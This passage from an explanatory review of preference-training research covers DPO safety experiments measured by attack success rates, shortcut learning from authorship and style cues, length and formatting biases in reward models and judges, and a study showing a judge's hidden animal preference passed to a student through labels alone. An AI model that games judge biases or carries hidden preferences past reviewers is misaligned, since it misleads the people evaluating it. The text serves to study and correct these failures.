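| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | Reward model | 0.30 | 0.22 |
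| Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Pairs made only of a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs and that mixed sources let them exploit superficial cues.

### The labels changed along with the authors

In the first three rows, each answer's source determined its label, without any comparison of the two answers, so the author-only check would score 100%. In the last row, a reward model compared the answers to label them. The drop from 0.56 to 0.16 for Llama therefore reflects both a change of author and a change in labelling method.

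A rule that labels answers by their source can get the label wrong. The models had already had some safety training, so some of their own answers were probably sound refusals. The rule marked those as rejected anyway, and DPO would then have trained the model away from refusing. That would be a failure of content, and it could happen even if the model never learned to recognise who wrote each answer.

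The two pooled datasets are a fairer comparison, because a reward model labelled those as well. A model's own answers still did better in all twelve comparisons, but by an average of 14 points over the smaller pool and 8 over the larger one, compared with 40 over the GPT-4o pairs. The pools also differ from a model's own answers in quality, and a reward model's labels can depend on who wrote the text, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on.

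The first row of the table keeps the chosen answers from the dataset's own pairs and replaces only the rejected ones, with text from the model in training. Compared with training on the original pairs, this raised the average attack success rate from 0.26 to 0.57. The chosen answers were the same, so neither their quality nor their familiarity can explain the increase. The model may have learned to tell the two sources apart, or the labels may have taught it to avoid its own refusals. Using a reward model to relabel the pairs made up of one GPT-4o answer and one of the model's own would help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues describe such a variant, but their full table of safety results leaves it out.

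The ranking also depends on how refusals are counted. On an older measure, which searches each response for stock refusal phrases, the pool of eleven models did best, with an average attack success rate of 0.36, compared with 0.54 for own answers. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, because a keyword search partly measures whether a model refuses in the usual words and may miss a refusal such as "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform".

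### Fast learning and easy separation

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. With a model's own answers, the loss started high and declined slowly. As in the two-feature example, the GPT-4o pairs soon lost their influence, so the models learned very little from further training on them.

Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It adds up weighted features of a text, so it can detect consistent differences but can't follow an argument. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. On pairs of the model's own answers, the scores overlapped much more. Across all the models and datasets, the safest models were those trained on pairs that were moderately easy to separate. The researchers suggest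 that very separable pairs encourage models to learn shortcuts, while pairs that are too hard to separate contain little usable signal.

Separability doesn't show what separates the answers, though. A linear classifier would easily tell a refusal from instructions for breaking into a computer because their content differs. Safety datasets need such pairs. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the pairs that prevented harm were more likely to contrast a refusal with an answer that complied. The author-only check helps here because it would score 50% if one model had written both the refusals and the compliant answers, however easy they were to tell apart.

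The researchers also tried to find the cue by removing possible cues from the pairs in the first row, which had given an attack success rate of 0.51. The rate was 0.49 when they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 0.60 when they stripped out list symbols, speaker labels and other leftover formatting, and 0.53 when they kept only pairs whose answers GPT-4 had rated equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so even the rise to 0.60 could be chance.

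None of the three is likely to be the whole explanation, but these controls don't test author recognition. In every version, the chosen answer came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, and many other clues to the author remained. In the experiment with five chat models, a classifier could usually identify the author even when the words were shuffled.

### When the author gives away the label and training still works

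In a small experiment, DPO greatly exaggerated a stylistic feature that always marked the chosen answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen answer had three bold section headings and the rejected answer had two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training with the labels reversed gave an average of 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in each answer gave 6.1.

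Despite that evidence, labels based only on who wrote each answer don't always ruin a model. Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without any judge looking at the answers. On a set of 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched Tülu 3, which was trained from the same starting point with answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o.

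They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which raised its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with the labels reversed instead lowered the score to 63.2. In both cases, knowing which model wrote each answer is enough to predict the label perfectly, so ease of separation can't explain why one helped and the other hurt. The differences are small, but they suggest that the model learned something from the 8-billion-parameter model's answers besides how to recognise them.

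In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went further and verified the labels. GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer to 24,248 programming problems, and another model wrote every rejected answer. All the chosen programs passed their tests, and each rejected program failed at least one. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, already trained on other GPT-4o answers.

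The researchers also used gibberish of matching length as the rejected answers. Gibberish is very easy to tell apart from a real answer, but it helped little more than further training on the chosen answers alone. Wrong programs paired with unrelated prompts worked better than gibberish, even after the researchers scrambled the code. So telling the two sources apart was not enough to produce the gain, and some of the gain came from the rejected text being about programming.

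Their main finding goes against the usual advice to use a model's own mistakes. A 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when rejected answers from a much smaller Llama model replaced those from the student's original version. Among rejected answers from the same source, those to which the student assigned lower probability also worked better. The WPO experiments suggested the opposite, but they concerned chat, where nobody can test an answer by running it.

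Curci and colleagues found another problem with labelling answers by author. They took a preference dataset with answers from many models, ranked by a language model, and generated new answers to the same prompts using one fixed larger model and one fixed smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points on four benchmarks of instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics. Training on the new pairs lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several combinations of models. The new pairs also replaced the language model's rankings with a rule that the larger model's answer is better. But when the researchers kept this rule and only added more authors, most of the models they tested recovered part of the gain, which suggests that having only two authors was one of the causes.

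A perfect score on the author-only check therefore means that a model *could* learn to pick the preferred answers without judging their content. Verified labels seem to reduce this risk, since following the author still leads towards correct answers. The safety pairs labelled by source gave no such assurance.

### Auditing a preference dataset

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs a full check of this kind on EmoPrefer, an emotion-recognition dataset. Each item contains a video clip, two model-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and a person's choice of the more accurate description. A judge model has to predict that choice, which ought to require comparing the descriptions with the video. The pairs have the same form as DPO pairs, so the procedure would work on those too.

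The researchers used 1,625 pairs with a clear preference. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical predictor, using only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. They trained it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every pair. The scores below are weighted F1, on which random guessing gets about 50.

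| Predictor | All pairs | Similar lengths | Label contradicts the authors' records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Author only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and author | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained 7B judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained 7B judge, text, video and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Same kind of judge, untrained | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

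Predictions based only on a description's length and author scored within a point of a trained 7-billion-parameter judge that had access to the video and sound, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Most of the predictive power came from the author, and comparing only descriptions of similar length barely changed the results.

Unlike the regression, the judges were not given the models' names, so the next step was to test whether the text reveals which model wrote it. A simple classifier based on word frequencies picked a description's author from seven models with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Every pair compared descriptions from two different models, so this cue was always available.

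Yang and colleagues then checked whether the regression depended on the names. Shuffling them reduced the author-only score to 47.3, no better than ignoring the input. Swapping the two names in a test pair reversed the combined version's prediction 45% of the time, compared with 32% for swapping the lengths.

The last column of the table is the most useful part of the audit. The seven models' descriptions won between 32% and 79% of their comparisons in the training data. A rule that always picks the description from the model with the better record matched the human choice on 66% of pairs. The researchers set aside the other 552 pairs, where the person preferred the description from the model with the worse record and the rule is therefore always wrong. A judge that assessed the descriptions without regard to who wrote them would have no reason to side with the rule, but trained judges did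 so on 63% to 80% of these pairs.

Even a good judge can score poorly on this slice, because it also collects annotation errors. Suppose author A wrote the better description in 80 of 100 pairs, and people mislabel one pair in five. They will prefer author B's description in 16 pairs where it is better and in 16 where it is worse, so a perfect judge would agree with only half of the labels that contradict A's record. Such errors are likely in EmoPrefer, which had a single annotator for each of these pairs. The trained judges still scored well below 50, which is consistent with their relying on who wrote each description.

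The untrained judge, which had seen no labels, chose the answer from the model with the better record on 64% of the same pairs. Yang and colleagues infer that it shares a stylistic preference with the annotators. Some of the seven models may also describe emotions better, and both the annotators and the judge may have favoured their answers for that reason.

### Removing the cue from the score

To find out whether any other signal was left, Yang and colleagues adapted a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had designed to remove length from a reward model. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss pulls the two apart:

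$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big\lvert\rho(r_Q,\,L)\big\rvert-\rho(r_L,\,L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when length has a correlation of 0 with the quality score and 1 with the length score. Another term keeps the weights behind the two outputs at right angles, so that they rely on different features. After training, the developer discards the length score and uses only $r_Q$.

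On human-ranked conversations this worked well. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the preferred answer was the longer one 66% of the time. The reward model could therefore predict preferences almost as well without relying on length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) extends the approach to several features at once, including vocabulary, sentiment and flattery.

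The EmoPrefer version has three outputs. One captures length, one captures the author's win rate, and the third, the content head, is meant to be uncorrelated with both. The text-only model scored 61.3 without the decorrelation loss. With it, the content head scored 50.5 on all pairs and 52.9 on pairs that contradict the authors' win rates. Its output no longer tracked the author's win rate, but it could no longer predict the human choice either.

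Despite this result, the labels may still contain judgements of content. Yang and colleagues warn that decorrelation may also remove real quality that goes along with style. If one model describes emotions more accurately than the others, any correct measure of accuracy will give its descriptions higher scores on average, and those scores will correlate with its win rate. The loss suppresses that correlation whether it comes from style or from accuracy. The content head can still learn which descriptions are better than their author's average, but it had only about 1,300 pairs at a time to learn from.

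Decorrelation can also overshoot. When the judge had video and audio as well, its content head became biased against authors with better records, scoring 46.2 overall and 58.4 on the contradicting pairs.

### Balancing who wins

Changing the data avoids some of these problems. Yang and colleagues recommend source-balanced pairing, in which any two authors each win half of the pairs that compare them, but they don't test it. Every $q_{AB}$ is then 0.5, and the accuracy of the author-only check falls to 50%. If A beats B in 80 of 100 pairs, a developer could keep all 20 of B's wins and 20 of A's. That discards 60 pairs, and it raises the share of mislabelled pairs if some of B's wins were annotation errors.

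If the authors' habits depend on the task, winners have to be balanced within each task as well as across the whole dataset. Curci and colleagues prove that their formula for the accuracy of a single style feature also holds within each type of prompt. Suppose one author writes all the chosen answers and uses lists in 80% of maths answers and 20% of advice answers, while another writes all the rejected answers and does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, lists are equally common among chosen and rejected answers overall. But a language model can easily tell maths from advice, and within each kind, the presence or absence of a list identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time.

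Drawing both answers from a large pool of authors makes style a weaker cue to the label, even without deliberate balancing, because an author who likes lists will sometimes write the rejected answer. But habits that the better authors share will still predict the label, as length will if stronger models generally write longer answers, however many models are in the pool.

The remaining option is to use pairs in which the same author wrote both answers. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models that rate generated video, where the author problem is at least as bad. On three benchmarks, the names of the two video generators alone predicted between 74.1% and 78.2% of human preferences. On all three, this was more accurate than VideoReward, an established reward model that takes the videos themselves as input. VideoReward's scores also seemed to reflect how often each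 generator had won in its training data. Clips from one generator, CogVideo, had won 44.8% of their comparisons in that data. On a newer benchmark, people preferred CogVideo's clips only 28.1% of the time, but the clips still won 40.9% of comparisons under VideoReward's scores. With only four generators to compare, the overall pattern could be a coincidence.

Their solution was to damage one property of a video, for example by shuffling its segments, so the original is better by construction. In five of their eight kinds of pair, both videos came from the same generator. A reward model trained on these pairs, with no human labels, scored 60.1% on the newer benchmark, against 56.3% for VideoReward, but did worse on three others. On at least two of those, a model can do well by recognising the generator, so a lower score is hard to interpret. The equivalent for text would be to change "75 g"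 to "70 g" in the rice answer and leave the rest alone.

### What a single author can still hide

If one model wrote both answers in a pair, the pair automatically passes the author-only check. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) shows that such pairs can still teach something that nobody would find by reading them.

The student model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five continuations for each list of numbers, such as "796, 689, 494". A second copy of the same model acted as the judge. It computed the probability of each continuation under a neutral system prompt and under one telling it that it loved cats. The continuations were ranked by how much the cat prompt raised their log-probability. The highest-ranked became the chosen answer and the lowest-ranked became the rejected answer. None of the pairs mentioned an animal.

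The researchers trained one copy of the student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. They then asked both copies for their favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions. The first copy gave "cat" a higher probability than the second on 82% of the questions. With a judge that loved lions, the figure for "lion" was 96%. With a judge that loved pandas, the figure for "panda" was only 52%, so that preference didn't transfer.

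Both copies had seen identical texts, so only the labels can explain the difference. An author classifier would find nothing, because the student wrote every answer, and a person checking the answers for quality would find nothing either. The judge had selected for slight statistical regularities in the numbers, which were enough to shift an unrelated preference.

This judge could pass on a bias much more easily than an ordinary one, because its score measured only the effect of the cat prompt. The researchers also tried a judge that compared two continuations and gave the label of the one it preferred. When its bias came only from the system prompt, the first copy favoured the target animal on 0% to 34% of the questions, which is the wrong direction. A judge that had acquired its bias through training did better with lions and pandas but still failed with cats. In all these experiments,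 the student and the judge also came from the same base model, and earlier work on hidden signals had found that this makes transfer stronger.

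## How much of a gain is length and formatting?

Length and formatting are the easiest parts of style to measure and the most studied. A judge's preference for long or heavily formatted answers can inflate a measured gain twice, first through the training labels and again in the final scores.

### Slightly longer in the data, twice as long in the output

Park, Ermon and colleagues (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences between chat replies and between summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers averaged only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the chat data and 8% longer in the summary data. After ordinary DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those it had trained on.

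The loss rewards the model for separating chosen from rejected answers, and nothing in it limits length to that of the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues derived a formula for the best possible model in which the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies is raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a kind of answer that is 1.1 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times its old weight. The formula predicts a stronger effect at smaller $\beta$, and Park's models did write longer answers when $\beta$ was smaller.

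Park and colleagues fix this by changing the goal from which DPO is derived. Suppose the model should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ and stay near the reference model, but also pay a price $\alpha$ for every token. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\lvert y\rvert$ is the number of tokens and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the reference model's. The best policy for this goal is

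$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\lvert y\rvert+\beta\log Z(x)$$

As in ordinary DPO, the $Z(x)$ term cancels when the loss compares two answers. With $m$ as the ordinary DPO margin, the new loss is

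$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)\big)\big]$$

The length penalty has a plus sign because the extra term attributes part of each preference to length. Training then has less of the preference to fit by changing the model's probabilities, so a long chosen answer counts for less.

Take a pair with one answer of 300 tokens and one of 200, and let $\alpha$ be 0.01. The length term is plus or minus 1. At the first step $m$ is zero, and the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma$ of minus the whole bracket:

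| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Weight in DPO | Weight with the length term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 tokens | 200 tokens | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.50 | 0.73 |

If a judge picks the longer answer in 73% of such pairs, the pushes towards long and short answers balance, since 0.73 × 0.27 equals 0.27 × 0.73. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 therefore cancels a preference of exactly that strength, even if the judge preferred the longer answers because they contained more useful advice.

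In the experiments, the length term brought answers back to nearly their original length. Win rates under a GPT-4 judge rose slightly for chat and fell slightly for summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. So most of the added length had done little to raise win rates, even under a judge known to favor long answers.

Park and colleagues also report win rates up to 20% higher at equal length, but that comparison is less informative because it compares regularised models with a small $\beta$ to ordinary ones with a $\beta$ of 0.5. The large $\beta$ shortened the ordinary models' answers by keeping those models close to their starting point, which also limited what else they could learn.

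### Dropping or discounting the extra tokens

DPO sums log ratios over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms whether it was chosen or rejected. If training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both a 300-token chosen answer and a 200-token rejected one, the log ratios are 6 and 4. The model then appears to prefer the chosen answer, even though the change per token is the same. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SamPO, which would use a random sample of 200 of the 300 tokens, bringing both sums to 4. Lu and colleagues considered averaging over tokens instead, but thought it would erase useful variation between tokens. They report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO with models of 2.8 to 13 billion parameters. Their explanation of the bias needs one correction,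 because an inflated margin $m$ reduces a pair's weight, which depends on $\sigma(-m)$. Long chosen answers gain influence because they contribute more token terms to the gradient, which sampling also prevents.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD-DPO, which keeps every token but gives less weight to those beyond the length of the shorter answer. It multiplies the log-probabilities of these later tokens by a fraction between 0 and 1. At 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at 0 it ignores the later tokens. With a fraction of 0.5, the last 100 tokens of the 300-token answer count as 50. Answers were 10% to 40% shorter than with DPO, and Liu and colleagues report better scores in chat and reasoning. Their theoretical argument relies on the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's probability, the same misleading quantity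 as in the 3D-Properties account, but the method doesn't depend on that argument. A more practical worry is that LD-DPO may discount the result of a worked solution, which usually comes at the end, such as "750 g" in a long answer to the rice problem.

All three losses date from 2024. Some later projects make the correction elsewhere. The LLM-jp-4 developers kept the ordinary DPO loss in 2026 and dropped pairs whose responses differed greatly in length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) corrects the reward model instead.

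### Taking length out of the score

A length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Dubois and colleagues introduced it for AlpacaEval in 2024. It comes from a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the form of its length term, and with only that term and the model's strength, the regression is

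$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})}=a+b\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the reference, $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference, $b$ is how strongly verdicts depend on length, and $a$ is the part that does not depend on length. The tanh function levels off near 1, so an answer that is already much longer than the reference gains almost nothing from further padding. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the adjusted win rate, $\sigma(a)$.

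Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers one standard deviation longer than the reference, and $b$ is 0.5. The log-odds of winning are 0.41, of which length accounts for $0.5\times\tanh(1)$, or 0.38. That leaves 0.03, which corresponds to an adjusted win rate of about 51%.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, avoid the regression by changing the reference answers. In their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 writes five references for each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference in the same length range. They use AdapAlpaca to re-examine TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The first two gains below are in percentage points.

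| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched references | Share left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 204, 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 193, 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% | 67% |

In percentage points, about two thirds of the 7B model's gain remains after matching, and more for the larger models. The last column, which compares log-odds, shows a smaller share because matching also raised the models' starting scores. On AlpacaEval, the 7B model went from 3.6% to 8.3%, which multiplies its odds of winning by 2.4. Against matched references, it went from 5.8% to 9.0%, which multiplies them by only 1.6. The log-odds comparison seems fairer because the Bradley-Terry model and the length regression both use that scale, though either comparison is defensible.

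These shares are rough. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one point, nearly as large as the 1.4 to 1.5 points that matching removed, although the change was in the same direction for all three models. The ranges are also wide enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word reference, so some of the length advantage may remain after matching.

TÜLU 2 shows how much of a DPO gain can remain after controlling for length. The experiment didn't vary where the training pairs came from, so it can't show how much of the advantage of training on a model's own answers would remain. In Sun and colleagues' second round, the advantage of Zephyr's own pairs over Llama's appeared only after the length adjustment.

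### Bold text, lists and emojis

Adjusting for length does not correct for formatting, and judges can have strong formatting preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed one formatting feature from answers that had it, then asked judges to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature, and an unbiased judge would have picked each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with emojis in 86.8% and with a list in 75.8%. ArmoRM, the reward model that chose the pairs in the *InCo-DPO* experiments, preferred bold text 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists.

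Biases this strong don't necessarily dominate the training data, because the two answers in a pair often have similar formatting. In UltraFeedback, 34.5% of chosen answers and 27.9% of rejected ones contain a list. By Curci and colleagues' formula, a guess based only on lists would pick the chosen answer 53% of the time. Bold text is rare in both groups.

A reward model can still learn a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues took a set of UltraFeedback pairs, removed every pair containing the feature under study, and then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in that the chosen one had the feature. The reward model's preference for the feature rose as follows.

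| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold (%) | Prefers lists (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn because it left no pairs in which a list lost, whereas ordinary data would include some.

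Training on a model's own answers did not prevent an increase in formatting. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt and used the reward models to pick the best and worst. DPO on these pairs made bold text and lists more frequent whichever reward model had picked the answers, including the one with no added bias. All of these pairs would have passed the author-only check.

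In a second experiment, the researchers trained a less format-prone Llama model on 60,000 prompts, either all at once or in three rounds with new answers each time. The three-round version used much more bold text and more lists. After its first 20,000 prompts, it already used them about as often as the other version did after all 60,000. A model that writes new answers every round can add more of whatever the reward model scored highly in the previous round. When the judge has similar preferences to the reward model, some of the measured benefit of on-policy data could therefore come from exploiting those preferences more efficiently.

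Deleting all pairs with formatted answers is a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. An adaptation of ODIN's two-score method worked better, lowering the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. This required skipping the decorrelation step for batches without any bold text.

Reward models trained on careful human labels can still differ greatly in their sensitivity to style. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people compared answers to about 40,000 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on the English part, which covers general, scientific and programming questions, and another on the part in 13 other languages. On RM-Bench, the English model picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong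 answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Adding headings, bold text and lists to the longer wrong answer lowered accuracy by another 4.9 points for the English model and 1.6 points for the multilingual one.

Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Its score on Arena-Hard, the set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 62.4 to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model and to 87.0 with the English one, whose scores depend more on length. The 17-point gap would fit with much of the gain on such tests being style. It could also come from the English reward model being better at recognising correct answers, as it was on another test, JudgeBench (73.7% against 69.4%), or from the different prompts used in the two training runs.

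### Style control on a public leaderboard

The same adjustment is possible for human votes. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answers they prefer. The ranking is a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model a strength. In 2024, LMSYS, which then ran the site, added four style features:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big),\qquad z_k\propto\frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}$$

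Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' strengths. Each $f_k$ is a count of tokens, headings, bold phrases or lists, and $\gamma$ contains the feature weights. Because of the division by the sum, a 20-token difference has little effect when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens but a large one when they have 40 and 20.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
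| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the features are scaled to one standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. Formatting has a much smaller effect once the regression includes length. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to formatting.

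Even a modest preference can change rankings substantially when models' scores are close. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from joint 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Cheerful answers did a little better than neutral ones, and emojis had almost no effect. People don't seem to share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emojis, so correcting an AI judge with weights estimated from human votes would miss part of its bias.

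The site, now called Arena, has continued to adjust the regression. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for search-based answers switched to the version without style features in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The entry implies that style control was the default on other boards. In May 2026, Arena began correcting votes collected mid-conversation for a preference for the answer on the left and for an advantage that models had when the same company's model had written the earlier turns. Visitors may have liked an answer that continued in the same manner, or they may have been using that company's model because they already preferred it.

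### When the longer answer is better

The main objection to all these corrections is that good answers are often longer for good reasons. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which adds both length and quality. A regression on past votes can't separate the two. Holding length fixed removes only padding if DPO teaches the model to restate the question in 60 words, but it removes part of a real improvement if the model uses those 60 words to check its arithmetic.

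Hu and colleagues found signs that judges don't simply prefer the longer answer. When they repeated the same GPT-4 answer three times, the tripled answer won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost badly. But these defects are crude, and a judge that notices them might still reward subtler padding.

The researchers also asked people to compare several kinds of GPT-4 answers with the standard AlpacaEval references, which GPT-4 wrote too, and with length-matched references. These are the win rates, in percent.

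| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | GPT-4 judge, matched references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled figures are furthest from the human ones. People clearly preferred the answers in the last row, yet the adjustment puts them slightly below even. The adjusted figure estimates what would happen at equal length, while the people in the first column compared answers of unequal length, so the gap doesn't establish a flaw in the method, although Hu and colleagues take it as one. People's votes also changed with the references, with concise answers winning nearly three times as often against short references as against the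 standard ones. People could have been responding to missing information or to an impression of thoroughness, and we can't tell which from the votes.

The matched comparison also has a problem, because it measures only which answer makes better use of a given number of words. A model gets no credit for writing 300 words instead of 100 when the question needs them.

For this reason, a length-controlled gain isn't necessarily the true gain. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama on answers from outside the model, its own answers became shorter, and its raw win rate fell while its length-controlled win rate rose. Whether the training helped depends on what the shorter answers left out, and someone would have to read them to find out. Publishing both win rates at least lets readers see that this question exists.

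### Equal length, unfamiliar wording

None of these controls corrects for stylistic familiarity, because they all work on a difference, either between the chosen and rejected answers or between a model's answer and its competitor's. In the rice example, Park's length term is zero for both the pair of lists and the pair of plain answers. SamPO and LD-DPO leave both pairs unchanged, and a length filter keeps both, although only the lists are familiar to a model that writes lists.

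When Sun, Yin and colleagues limited models to one short paragraph, so that length and layout hardly varied, the models' wording was still distinctive. In safety training, controlling for length and leftover formatting didn't clearly reduce the harm from mixed-source pairs. A judge may also prefer wording that is familiar to it, which counting tokens or bullets wouldn't detect.

Controlling for layout can accidentally change familiarity. Stripping the bullets from every answer in a dataset removes differences in list use between chosen and rejected answers, but it also makes all the text less like the output of a model that usually writes lists. If that model then learned less, the experimenter might attribute the earlier gain to a formatting bias, when the model had only lost the benefit of a familiar layout.

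## Do the judges themselves favour familiar text?

A judge that favours wording close to its own can distort both the training labels and the final score, as can a judge that favours length. The risk is greater when the model that labels the training pairs is related to the model that scores the result. For LLM-jp-4, both came from OpenAI, so it could have learned phrasings from the labels that the scoring model then favoured.

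Text can be familiar to the judge, to the model in training, or to both. Suppose two copies of a model that writes lists are trained on pairs that teach the same arithmetic. One copy learns from the model's own lists and keeps writing lists, while the other learns from an outside model's plain prose and switches to prose. Suppose also that both copies solve exactly the same problems after training, and that each judge picks the layout it would use itself 60% of the time when two answers are equally correct.

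| Grader | Layout familiar to the grader | Win rate of the copy trained on its own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge from the trained model's family | Lists | 60% |
| Judge from the outside author's family | Plain prose | 40% |
| Program that checks for 750 g | None | 50% (all ties) |

A researcher who used only the first judge would conclude that models learn better from familiar text, even though both copies learned the same amount. That judge and the trained model belong to the same family, so the same text is familiar to both.

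The main comparisons of own and outside answers avoid the simple problem of a judge favouring its own writing, since the trained models were mostly Llama, Zephyr and Gemma and the AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4 Turbo. In the safety experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, any such bias should have worked against the result. GPT-4o rated the responses of models trained on GPT-4o's answers as far more harmful than those of models trained only on answers they had generated themselves.

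### The perplexity explanation

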